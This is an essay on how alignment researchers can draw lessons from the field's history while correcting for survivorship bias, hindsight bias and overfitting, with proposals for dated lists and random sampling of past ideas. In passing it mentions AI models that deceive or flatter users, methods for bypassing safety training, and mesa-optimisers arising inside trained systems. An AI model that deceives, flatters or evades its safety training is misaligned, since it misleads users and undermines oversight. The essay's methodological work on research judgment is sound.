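# Drawing research lessons from the short and selectively remembered history of AI alignment

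## Why researchers study past alignment ideas, and how that can mislead them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist now, pursue the aims their developers intend. The field is young, and researchers disagree about which problems to work on. Some study the mathematics of ideal reasoning. Others train language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, and study how they behave. No experiment can settle in advance which of these directions will succeed, so researchers choose largely by judgment, and many develop that judgment by studying the field's past.

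Such judgment is usually called research taste. The entry *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the field's discussion, describes it as an intuition that leads people toward productive questions. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, applies it more broadly to every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to chase, which experiment would settle a question, and when to give up. From here on, research taste means the judgment researchers use to pick problems and approaches before the results are in.

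### Why feedback on taste is scarce

Nanda compares acquiring taste with training a neural network. A network starts with more or less arbitrary settings and guesses badly. Training checks its guess on each example against the right answer and adjusts the settings slightly, and with enough varied examples the guesses become good. On Nanda's account, a researcher's intuitions improve in much the same way, but some get far fewer examples to learn from than others. Experiments often give results within hours or days, so a researcher who finishes one every other working day gets over a hundred corrections a year. Finding out whether a research idea was good may take months, and a researcher whose projects take four months gets only three corrections a year.

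Those three are also hard to interpret. A project can fail because of bad luck or clumsy execution as well as a poor choice at the start, and the researcher has to work out which it was. Nanda advises writing down predictions in advance and reviewing them afterwards, so that the researcher learns more from each case.

In alignment, it can take longer than months to find out whether research was useful. Much of the work concerns risks from AI systems that nobody has built yet, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that such research often lacks any outcome to check it against. A team may learn within half a year that its method works on today's models and still not know whether the method was worth having.

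Olah's remedy is to accept worse feedback in exchange for far more of it. He proposes five exercises:

- Write down a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings that still seem wrong after some thought.
- Watch for other people trying ideas one has had oneself, and compare their results with what one expected. Anyone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue, so this feedback costs nothing.
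- Interview other researchers about how they pick problems.
- Read the history of science and ask why some people worked on important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
- Ask where one's own taste, and that of one's community, has gone wrong over the last few years, and put the case for a rival school as strongly as possible.

Olah acknowledges that this feedback is noisier than feedback from carrying out the idea. A study by Baig and colleagues gives some sense of how noisy a mentor's rating might be. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The raters then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again. Agreement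 across all the revised ratings was 49%. It was 68% among the ratings that people now held with strong confidence, but that figure rests on 65 comparisons. When confident raters scored two proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale, others agreed with their preference about 80% of the time.

Proposals from a single model may resemble one another more than a student's best and worst ideas do, so the 53% probably understates what a mentor can offer. Agreement also doesn't show that a judgment is right. Still, a student who collects one lukewarm score per idea is getting mostly noise, and would do better to focus on the ideas a mentor strongly likes or dislikes.

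### Judging old ideas with the outcome hidden

Past research offers another source of examples. A researcher takes an old idea, reads its original statement without looking at what became of it, writes down whether it looked worth pursuing and why, and then compares that judgment with the outcome. This takes an afternoon, while the original project took months or years. An episode is one past research idea or programme together with what became of it. After studying several episodes, the researcher starts to notice patterns and form lessons, which are general rules about which research to do. A backtest is a check of a rule against past cases, as if someone had applied it at the time. The term comes from finance, where traders test an investment strategy on old prices before risking money on it.

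Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a controlled version of the exercise in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and gave them pairs of methods with the same goal, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safety training. The descriptions left out the results, and the specialists had to say which method had done better on more of the standard tests. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five specialists judged each topic, and 68% of the specialists had published on the topic they judged.

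The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The best specialist in each topic reached 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those people afterwards, by their scores on the same pairs, so some of them will have been lucky. Individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of consensus because five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

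This result undermines the confidence of anyone who reads an old paper and feels sure they could have predicted its outcome, but it does not show that research taste is an illusion. Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and a group whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about one time in twelve. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and predicting which of two methods will do better on a set of tests is a much narrower task than choosing a line of research to pursue for three years.

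The same study also provides the best evidence for learning from past ideas. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs with their outcomes and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after June 2024. Training raised its accuracy from 51.9%, close to chance, to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the specialists had judged, the full system scored 64.4%. Past outcomes can evidently improve predictions about new ideas, at least when there are thousands of cases, each with a clear winner, and the new cases resemble the old, but the history of alignment offers far fewer cases.

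### A dated outline of the field

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how suddenly machine intelligence might overtake human intelligence. LessWrong opened in 2009. Yudkowsky's organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to focus on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who later joined OpenAI, reports that in 2015 MIRI's Nate Soares described its work as looking for what would remain unsolved even if the challenge of aligning AI were far simpler.

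OpenAI opened in December 2015. In 2016 Dario Amodei and co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Paul Christiano argued for prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning AI built with known methods such as deep learning and no new insight into intelligence. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simple simulated agents on human judgments of their behaviour, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Around 2018 researchers were discussing three proposals for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check: Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling.

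OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. By 2021 it was developing WebGPT, which could browse the internet. In January 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Over the following year developers used reinforcement learning to train agents that write software and operate computers over many steps. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery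 of the user.

### How the exercise misleads

A researcher who studies this history can overfit it, which means drawing lessons that fit accidents of the past cases and so do worse on new ones. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a study of historical judgment from about 1980, compares an overfitted theory to a suit cut so exactly to one man in one pose that it fits nobody else, and stops fitting him as soon as he breathes out. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in finance, where people try many variations of a strategy on the same historical prices.

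Past alignment ideas can mislead researchers because people remember them unevenly, tell their history too neatly, and fit the lessons to a single paradigm shift.

#### Uneven memory

People remember the ideas that led somewhere and a handful of famous failures, and forget the rest. For example, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy replied to the exercises on Olah's page that most of his best work had come from ideas that everyone at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted or that people still remember.

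Suppose that colleagues scorned 200 ideas, of which 10 worked, and welcomed 40 ideas, of which 10 also worked. Someone who remembers only the successes counts ten of each and concludes that colleagues' opinions don't predict success. But welcomed ideas succeeded 25% of the time and scorned ones 5%, which can only be seen by counting the failures that people forget. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes people's general habit of attending to cases in which two things occurred together and neglecting those in which only one of them did, or neither.

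#### Stories that are too tidy

Histories of a field usually describe a chain of events in which one idea exposed a difficulty, the difficulty prompted a second idea, and the second idea won. If a story has five independent links, each 90% likely to be true, the whole story has only a 59% chance of being true. Adding detail lowers that chance further, even as it makes the story more satisfying to read.

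Tidy explanations of past results are also easy to produce. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* pairs "haste makes waste" with "he who hesitates is lost". Each sounds wise alone, and together they can explain any result. Research advice has similar pairs, so an idea's success can be explained by saying its author was right to ignore the critics, and its failure by saying the author should have listened to them. A reader who already knows the outcome will rarely notice that the opposite maxim was available.

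A community also has reason to settle on one version of its past because a shared account helps people work together, whether or not it is accurate. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events, and describes them balancing the need to interpret history correctly against the need to agree on an interpretation. How often people repeat an account is therefore poor evidence that it is true, and the same problem applies to published retrospectives of the alignment field.

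#### Lessons tuned to a single paradigm shift

A paradigm shift here means a change in the kind of AI system that alignment research is about. The largest so far was the rise of large language models, and much of what people now think of older alignment ideas depends on how those ideas related to that one shift.

Two ideas from before the change, one that flourished afterwards and one that faded, will differ in other ways too. The one that flourished might have relied on experiments, come from a company, needed a lot of computing power and contained few theorems. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* points out that two cases that differ in one respect will, if measured finely enough, differ in almost any other respect, so each of those differences correlates perfectly with the outcome. Adding more ideas from the same period helps less if the ones that flourished did so for the same reason.

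One researcher may conclude from the short history of AI alignment that empirical work beats theory, and another that the best methods are those that improve with more computing power. Both rules fit that history, and they lead to the same choices as long as the most promising experiments also benefit from more computing power. But if a later kind of system is too dangerous to experiment on freely, researchers following the first rule will still favour experiments, while those following the second may choose a method they can develop only through theory.

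## Listing past ideas so that the forgotten ones are included

To test a lesson such as "empirical work beats theory", a researcher needs a set of past cases. The easiest way to get one is to write down every alignment idea that comes to mind. That list will miss ideas people no longer talk about, and people stop talking about ideas for many reasons besides failure.

### How ideas drop out of memory

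Many failures are never published. A team whose method fails after three months of work often moves on without writing it up, and much of the field's discussion happens in private documents. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, used only public information. It was meant to include early-stage work that is hard to describe but, by its own account, mostly failed and captured the kind of problem someone could already write a paper about.

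Other ideas are still in use under a new name. Alignment researchers once worried about "optimization daemons", meaning goal-seeking processes that training might accidentally create inside an AI system. Later writers called them mesa-optimisers. In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda published a method for imitating a human teacher while limiting the harm the imitator could do. The forum post about the paper made clear that mesa-optimisers were the target, but the term does not appear in the paper itself, so anyone searching for it would miss the paper.

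Authors also leave the field, and there may then be nobody left to defend an idea or explain why it failed. Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviewed the field's output every year from 2016 to 2021, looked up the doctoral students who had won Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships in 2018 and 2019. Judging by the abstracts on their websites, over half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021. However, the fellowship was apparently never meant only for safety research, so some of them may not have planned to do any.

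Successful ideas can also disappear, by becoming ordinary practice. A newcomer today may think of reinforcement learning from human feedback as how companies train chatbots rather than as an alignment idea. Later work on such ideas may then go unrecorded. Rohin Shah, who began a weekly newsletter on alignment research in 2018, writes in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021) that a small advance in learning from human feedback could be very important and still not be worth telling other alignment researchers about.

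A few failures, by contrast, are widely remembered. MIRI worked on agent foundations in public for years, so its disappointments are much better known than a doctoral student's abandoned experiments. People who read about one famous failure in five essays may also treat it as five pieces of evidence.

How a field judges work in the meantime also affects which ideas last. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine learning relies so heavily on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods, that ideas which score badly have nowhere to survive. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers turned away from neural networks because a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day. Neural networks recovered once researchers had more data, faster chips and better training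 methods. Similarly, researchers had described neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical translation dominated until about 2014. Someone listing failed ideas in 2005 might well have included both neural networks and neural machine translation.

These cases show that an idea can look like a failure for years and then recover, but not how often that happens, because Lotfi and colleagues picked ideas that came back, and ideas that deservedly lost on the benchmarks are much harder to name. Their example of the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which pit two neural networks against each other to produce realistic images, is weaker. A reviewer doubted whether the paper was strong enough for a leading conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

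### How uneven forgetting creates a false lesson

Suppose the field has produced 100 ideas, of which 50 relied on experiments and 50 were purely theoretical, and 10 of each kind succeeded. People remember 9 of the 10 successes in each group. They remember only 4 of the 40 failed experimental ideas, because most were never published, but they remember 20 of the 40 failed theoretical ideas, which their authors had defended in public.

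| | Experimental ideas | Theoretical ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Successes remembered | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Failures remembered | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Success rate among remembered ideas | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| True success rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Someone working from memory would conclude that experimental ideas succeed more than twice as often, when the two kinds do equally well. The cause is easier to see in odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

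remembered odds = true odds × (share of successes remembered ÷ share of failures remembered)

The true odds of success are 10 to 40, or 0.25, in both groups. Among remembered experimental ideas, the odds are 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.25, a success rate of 69%. Among remembered theoretical ideas, they are 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.45, a success rate of 31%.

If people remembered 10% of the failures in both groups, both kinds of idea would appear to succeed 69% of the time. That would make everyone too optimistic about research, but it wouldn't make experiments look better than theory. The false lesson arises because people remember failed theories five times as often as failed experiments. Asking more people won't correct this bias if they all remember the same cases.

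### Do people forget failed warnings?

Some participants in online debates about AI risk similarly complain that people forget the warnings that turn out wrong, but treat the forecaster as an oracle when one comes true, even if the harm is much milder than predicted. A forecaster could then list every conceivable danger and get credit for the few that occur. If people remember 90% of the fulfilled warnings and 10% of the failed ones, a forecaster who is right 20% of the time will seem right 69% of the time.

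The complaint is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it with. LessWrong's members vote each year on older posts, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists the leading posts from 2022 after the first round. "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, came first, which fits the complaint. But Paul Christiano's reply, which set out where he agreed and disagreed, came fourth, so readers evidently remembered criticism as well as alarm. The vote is weak evidence of how people treat warnings that have failed, because it took place less than two years after the posts appeared, when nobody could know whether most of the predictions were right.

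A proper test would collect all the warnings as people wrote them at the time and compare how often later writers mention the ones that failed and the ones that came true. It would do the same for reassurances, since a prediction that some danger won't appear can also fail. One participant in the debate suggested trying to reproduce a predicted failure in a small test system and then in a more realistic one, and giving the warning no credit if the failure fades as the setting becomes more realistic. That would catch some exaggerated warnings, but others are harder to score because a warning may only be early, or people may have prevented the harm by acting on it.

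The same participant thought this kind of forgetting helped explain why people rate the danger so highly when it might be very low. That goes too far, because correcting for forgotten warnings brings a forecaster's record down to its true level, which could still be worrying. Another participant reasonably replied that a bias in what the public notices is little help in deciding which arguments are correct.

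### Evidence from companies and mutual funds

Business and finance offer better evidence, because researchers there can often count the failures. Managers learn by watching other organisations, but they can only watch the survivors, and business books and the press concentrate on the most successful of those. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell shows that this can create false beliefs about good management, and in particular can make risky practices look better than they are.

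Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year, while half of 100 bold companies earn 25% and the other half lose 15%. Both groups average 5%. If the companies that lose money close, an observer sees bold companies earning 25% and cautious ones earning 5%, and concludes that boldness raises earnings. Someone who studies famous alignment researchers could make the same mistake about long-shot projects, because the researchers whose long shots failed are harder to find.

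According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell thinks people could use statistics to correct for missing cases but don't, because psychological biases mislead them even about failures they know well. A complete list of past ideas therefore won't be enough if the reader already knows how each one turned out.

Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, show how large the distortion can be. Funds that perform badly tend to close or merge, and many databases list only the funds that still exist. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) assembled records of all the diversified American share funds they could find from 1962 to 1995. Of these 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end of the period, and those had earned about 4% a year less than the survivors.

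Carhart and colleagues then measured how much average returns rose when they left out the funds that had disappeared. The difference was only 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. They attribute the increase to the fact that funds usually close after several bad years, so the longer a sample continues after a given year, the more chances there are for that year's poor results to drop out of it. The yearly error would be the same in samples of any length if one bad year were enough to close a fund. If alignment ideas fade in a similar way, people's picture of 2016 will be more distorted than their picture of 2024.

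The study also supports the reasoning in the invented example. Studying only survivors distorts a comparison between kinds of fund when the survivor bias is larger for one kind than for another. Other comparisons may not be distorted.

The figure of 1% a year doesn't apply to alignment, since nobody measures research ideas in annual returns. Researchers may also abandon a good idea because its author changed jobs, while a fund with excellent results rarely closes. But the fund study gives some sense of how hard it is to recover a complete record. Even after a thorough search, Carhart and colleagues had no returns for 53 of the funds that had disappeared, often because they were too small to appear in any published source.

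### Lists that predate the outcomes

In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) avoided this problem by following all the funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged. Alignment researchers can do the same with a dated list, which is a list of ideas compiled on a known date, before their outcomes were known.

Several existing sources could provide a list of past ideas. Larks wrote yearly reviews to help donors choose between organisations. Shah kept a public spreadsheet of every summary in his *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). Another team has published yearly "shallow reviews", beginning in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. LessWrong's annual review also produces a list each year, though it does so in hindsight.

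| Series | Period | What an entry is | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks's reviews | 2016 to 2021 | A paper or post, grouped by organisation | One donor's reading |
| Alignment Newsletter | April 2018 to at least July 2022 | A paper or post, with a summary and often an opinion | Shah's judgment, with some help from contributors |
| Shallow reviews | 2023 to 2025 | A research agenda, with links to work on it | A team's search of public work |
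| LessWrong annual review | Posts from 2018 onwards | A post | Members' votes, at least a year later |

Larks's reviews are probably the best source for their period. The 2021 edition ends with a list, with dates, of every article that received its own paragraph, and the text tags each one by topic, such as agent foundations or interpretability. But coverage was uneven, because Larks could include everything from an organisation that produced one report but chose only the most interesting items from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a prolific group at Berkeley. Larks also mostly followed the custom of not mentioning poor work, so the weakest ideas of each year are largely missing.

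The newsletter's main advantage is that Shah often recorded his opinion of an article soon after it came out, which is valuable evidence of how an idea looked at the time. However, his interests affected what he included. In its first year the spreadsheet contained nothing from before 2018 and often left out good work on agent foundations, which Shah found hard to understand. By 2021 he was summarising fewer articles per issue and, as he acknowledges, choosing them partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. A researcher comparing theory with experiment should therefore be careful about relying on the newsletter alone.

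The first shallow review covered live agendas, as its title indicates, so it would leave out ideas that people had abandoned. Comparing successive editions is more useful, because an agenda that appears one year and is missing the next may be one that people forget. The 2025 edition makes this easier, with headings for organisations that published nothing that year and for a "graveyard". The reviews have grown from about 200 links in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers searched harder. A random sample from all three editions combined would be mostly 2025 entries, so it is better to draw separately from each year.

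LessWrong's annual review is the least suitable of the four. The announcement of *The LessWrong 2022 Review* asked members to consider whether a post "actually turn[ed] out to be valuable", so how a post turned out helped decide whether it got onto the list. Members nominated 339 posts from 2022, according to RobertM, out of the thousands that LessWrong says are published each year. The review is still useful as a record of what people remember. A researcher could take ideas from Larks's 2021 list and check how many LessWrong's members later voted for, allowing for the many academic papers that never appeared on the forum.

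None of these series covers the years before 2016, when much of the early work on agent foundations was done. Larks's last review ends in November 2021, and the first shallow review came two years later. The newsletter covers part of that gap, as does *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview that lists research groups with their aims and approximate staff numbers.

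Dated lists are still selective, because their compilers chose ideas that looked interesting or promising, even though they didn't know which would succeed. A lesson drawn from such a list applies to ideas that an informed person would have noticed at the time, but it may not hold for ideas that nobody thought worth listing.

### A rule for drawing cases

A researcher with a good list can still spoil it by picking the familiar entries. To prevent this, the researcher should write down the rule for drawing cases before reading the entries, and preferably show it to someone else. A workable rule would be:

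1. Name the list, the edition, the lesson to be tested and the number of ideas to draw, such as ten.
2. Define which entries count. For instance, include anything that proposes a method or a line of research, and exclude surveys, news and policy proposals.
3. Number the eligible entries in the order they appear, and choose among them with a random-number generator, using a starting value fixed in advance.
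4. If two of the chosen entries describe the same idea under different names, merge them and draw one more.
5. Keep every other idea drawn, however obscure or dull it seems.
6. Spend the same amount of time tracing each idea, say two hours, and search for its authors and for later names as well as its original title.
7. Record an idea as untraced if the search finds nothing, and don't replace it with an easier one.

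Someone who remembers an important case that wasn't drawn can discuss it separately but shouldn't add it to the count. If the lesson compares two kinds of idea, the researcher can draw the same number of each, telling them apart by labels from the time, such as Larks's tags.

Drawing ideas at random removes the bias towards famous cases, but a small sample is still noisy. In the invented example, a researcher who drew ten experimental and ten theoretical ideas from the full hundred would see a gap of 20 percentage points or more about a third of the time, even though the true rates are equal. That gap would be as likely to favour theory as experiment, whereas relying on memory favoured experiment every time.

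Untraced ideas add further uncertainty, which the researcher can state as a range. If two of ten ideas succeeded, five failed and three left no trace, the success rate in the sample is between 20% and 50%. Most of the missing three may have failed, but an idea that became standard practice under another name would be just as hard to find.

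## Reconstructing what was known and grading what happened

Once a researcher has drawn a set of past ideas, they need to find out how promising each one looked when someone had to decide whether to pursue it, and how it turned out. Researchers who look only at results will praise lucky guesses and blame people for reasonable bets that failed. Results can also be hard to grade, because an idea can succeed in one respect and fail in another, and the verdict may change within a few years.

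### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in three experiments in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read short passages about events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group saw only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

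| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, giving 24 comparisons like those in the table. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds. If the same holds for research ideas, a reader who learns that an idea succeeded will think it had a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2) when they would otherwise have given it 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, so surprising successes may be the hardest to judge fairly.

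Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for those who knew no outcome. Someone rereading alignment papers from 2016 may likewise notice every remark about language and overlook equally confident remarks about game-playing agents.

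In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who knew no outcome, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. The third task is the closest to what a historian of alignment does, which is to imagine what other people could see at the time.

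People can reasonably learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and who then hears of another Gurkha victory. That judge should now put the Gurkhas' chances in such a war above 50%. In the same way, the success of training on human feedback is a reason to expect more from similar methods today, but it doesn't show that people in 2017 had good reason to expect that success.

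People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they were asked to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks replications of the paper, lists three. One from 2021 repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT counts the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. However, Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, so the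 two failures probably cast more doubt on the exact size of the bias than on its existence.

### What reduces hindsight bias

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Fischhoff concludes in his review that warnings have no discernible effect, and *I knew it all along* reports that the bias persisted in a 1977 study even when participants knew about it and were told to avoid it. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it either. An early meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a later one, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation.

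Thinking of reasons for other outcomes reduces hindsight bias more effectively. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer, and others did so after learning which one was supposedly correct. Giving a reason why each diagnosis might have been right reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who try to think of ten can mistake the difficulty of doing so for a sign that nothing else could have happened.

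Written forecasts protect against faulty memory. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants tried to recall how confident they had been before a task, and their memories were skewed towards how well they had done. An intervention aimed at their awareness of their own thinking made no significant difference. Writing down a reason with the forecast also makes the forecast easier to remember correctly.

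A written forecast can show how seriously someone took possibilities other than the one they mainly expected. In 2023, Paul Christiano recalled that in 2018 and 2019 he had mainly expected developers to spend most of their computing power on reinforcement learning, and he said he had been wrong. But in autumn 2018 he had also written down a 7.5% chance that by 2028 reinforcement learning on short tasks would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave another 7.5% to a case in which such training produced models that were smart enough, but engineering problems delayed their effects.

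### Judging a past choice with a cut-off date

A cut-off date is the date after which a person judging a past choice may use no information. A researcher can apply one as follows:

1. State a choice that someone actually faced. "Should a doctoral student in July 2017 spend two years on training AI from human feedback?" is a choice, while "Was human feedback a good idea?" isn't.
2. Set the cut-off at the date of that choice.
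3. Ask a colleague to collect documents from before the cut-off, including the original proposal, criticism of it, rival proposals and evidence of what AI systems could then do.
4. Decide what will count as success, and by when.
5. Write one or two reasons why the idea might succeed and the same number why it might fail.
6. Write down a probability of success.
7. Look up the outcome and compare it with the forecast, leaving the original notes unchanged.

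In July 2017 the student could see that training with human feedback worked on simple simulated agents. By January 2020 there was also GPT-2, and by the end of January 2022 there was InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback. Each made the method a safer choice, so someone who took it up in 2022 deserves less credit for foresight than someone who did so in 2017.

Later summaries are a poor substitute for documents from the time. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) note that hindsight bias can appear even in written work such as Wikipedia articles. Forum posts and papers also change after publication, so the colleague should look for an archived copy or the first version. A colleague who knows the outcome may also pick documents that point towards it. Agreeing beforehand on a rule for choosing documents, such as taking every comment posted on the original proposal within a month, makes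 this less likely.

These steps can't make anyone forget an outcome they know, so they work best on obscure ideas or with readers from outside the field. Language models could also act as judges, but their training data may include the outcomes. A reading group can measure its own bias by copying Fischhoff's design. Half the members get only the documents, the other half also learn the outcome, and everyone estimates the idea's chance of success at the time. With ten members, the result will be very noisy, but the group can combine results from many ideas.

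One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because an idea with a 20% chance of success should succeed one time in five. A researcher needs a set of forecasts to check whether ideas given a 20% chance succeeded about that often.

### A dispute about what "the problem" was

Around 2023, a forum writer complained that alignment researchers had changed their account of what they used to find difficult. The writer's example was a 2019 post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, "Learning Preferences by Looking at the World". The post discussed household robots that do what their instructions reward but ignore everything the instructions leave out, so a cleaning robot might break a vase. It treated how robots behave in unfamiliar conditions as a separate problem and set it aside.

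The writer imagined someone building a robot, between 2024 and 2029, that cleaned well, respected basic moral norms and let its owner shut it down. On a plain reading of the post, a substantial part of the problem would then be solved. But the writer expected many people on LessWrong to respond that the hard part had always been AI far more intelligent than people.

Other participants answered with documents from the time. One quoted a commenter's warning that a method suited to house-cleaning robots would probably stop helping at some point between there and superintelligence. Another, speaking for MIRI, cited a paper from its first research agenda, in 2014 or 2015, about software that can understand language but still acts on a mistaken version of its programmers' intentions. The forum writer replied that neither document contained a prediction that AI of roughly human ability would reliably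 do what people asked. Expecting a method to fail on superintelligence doesn't imply expecting it to work on weaker systems, and a machine can understand an instruction without following it.

Shah responded by describing how his own views had changed. When he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to construct a utility function, a mathematical description of what an AI should value. He now considers that clearly wrong, and thinks he had come close to his current views by the middle of 2019. He still continued some projects based on the older view, partly because he liked to finish what he started and had a thesis to write. He also warned against reading too much into posts and papers for machine-learning researchers, since a reviewer might reject a paper simply for giving the safety of very advanced AI as its purpose. A document from before the cut-off may therefore not reflect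 what its authors believed.

Both sides have a point. Some researchers said at the time that a well-behaved household robot would leave the main problem unsolved, but the participants produced little evidence that anyone had predicted such a robot would be easy to train. A fair reconstruction would give separate probabilities to three claims: that AI will understand what people want, that people can train AI of about human ability to act on that understanding in ordinary use, and that the same training will still work on much more capable systems. The forum writer relied mainly on GPT-4's behaviour. Developers have since trained agents with much more reinforcement learning, so the second claim needs checking again.

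### Four questions for grading an outcome

"Did it work?" is too vague to produce consistent grades. It covers at least four questions, and the answers often differ.

**Was the claim true?** The grader should check the claim, as stated in the original proposal, against later evidence. Sometimes there is no claim to check. In the same discussion, the participant from MIRI said the organisation had mostly not predicted the path AI would take. But before the rise of deep learning, it had predicted that more computing power without deep new insights was less likely to be the key to progress, and the participant accepted that this was wrong. A grader can mark that prediction as false, but should record predictions MIRI never made as missing rather than correct.

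Papers, product documentation and code are fairly good evidence of whether a method was used. Its use shows that people found it worthwhile, perhaps because it was cheap or made a product more pleasant.

**Did it reduce risk?** Alignment researchers care about this question most, and it is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened without the idea. If developers would have invented the same method a year later, only the effect of having it a year sooner counts.

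**Did it lead to something better?** An idea can fail and still give later researchers a tool, a clearer question or a reason to try something else. The grader should be able to name the later work and show how it drew on the earlier idea.

### How verdicts on human feedback changed

In 2017, human feedback could train simple simulated agents, but the method had little practical use. By the end of 2022, it had helped produce ChatGPT, and almost anyone would have graded its practical use a success.

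People still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced risk. Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended the work in a January 2023 essay. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems of supervision until they have a basic solution working. He also thought the work had done little to speed up AI, because other techniques could have made language models nearly as useful and developers would eventually have adopted human feedback anyway. His critics thought it had helped turn language models into a popular product, which drew more money into building powerful AI.

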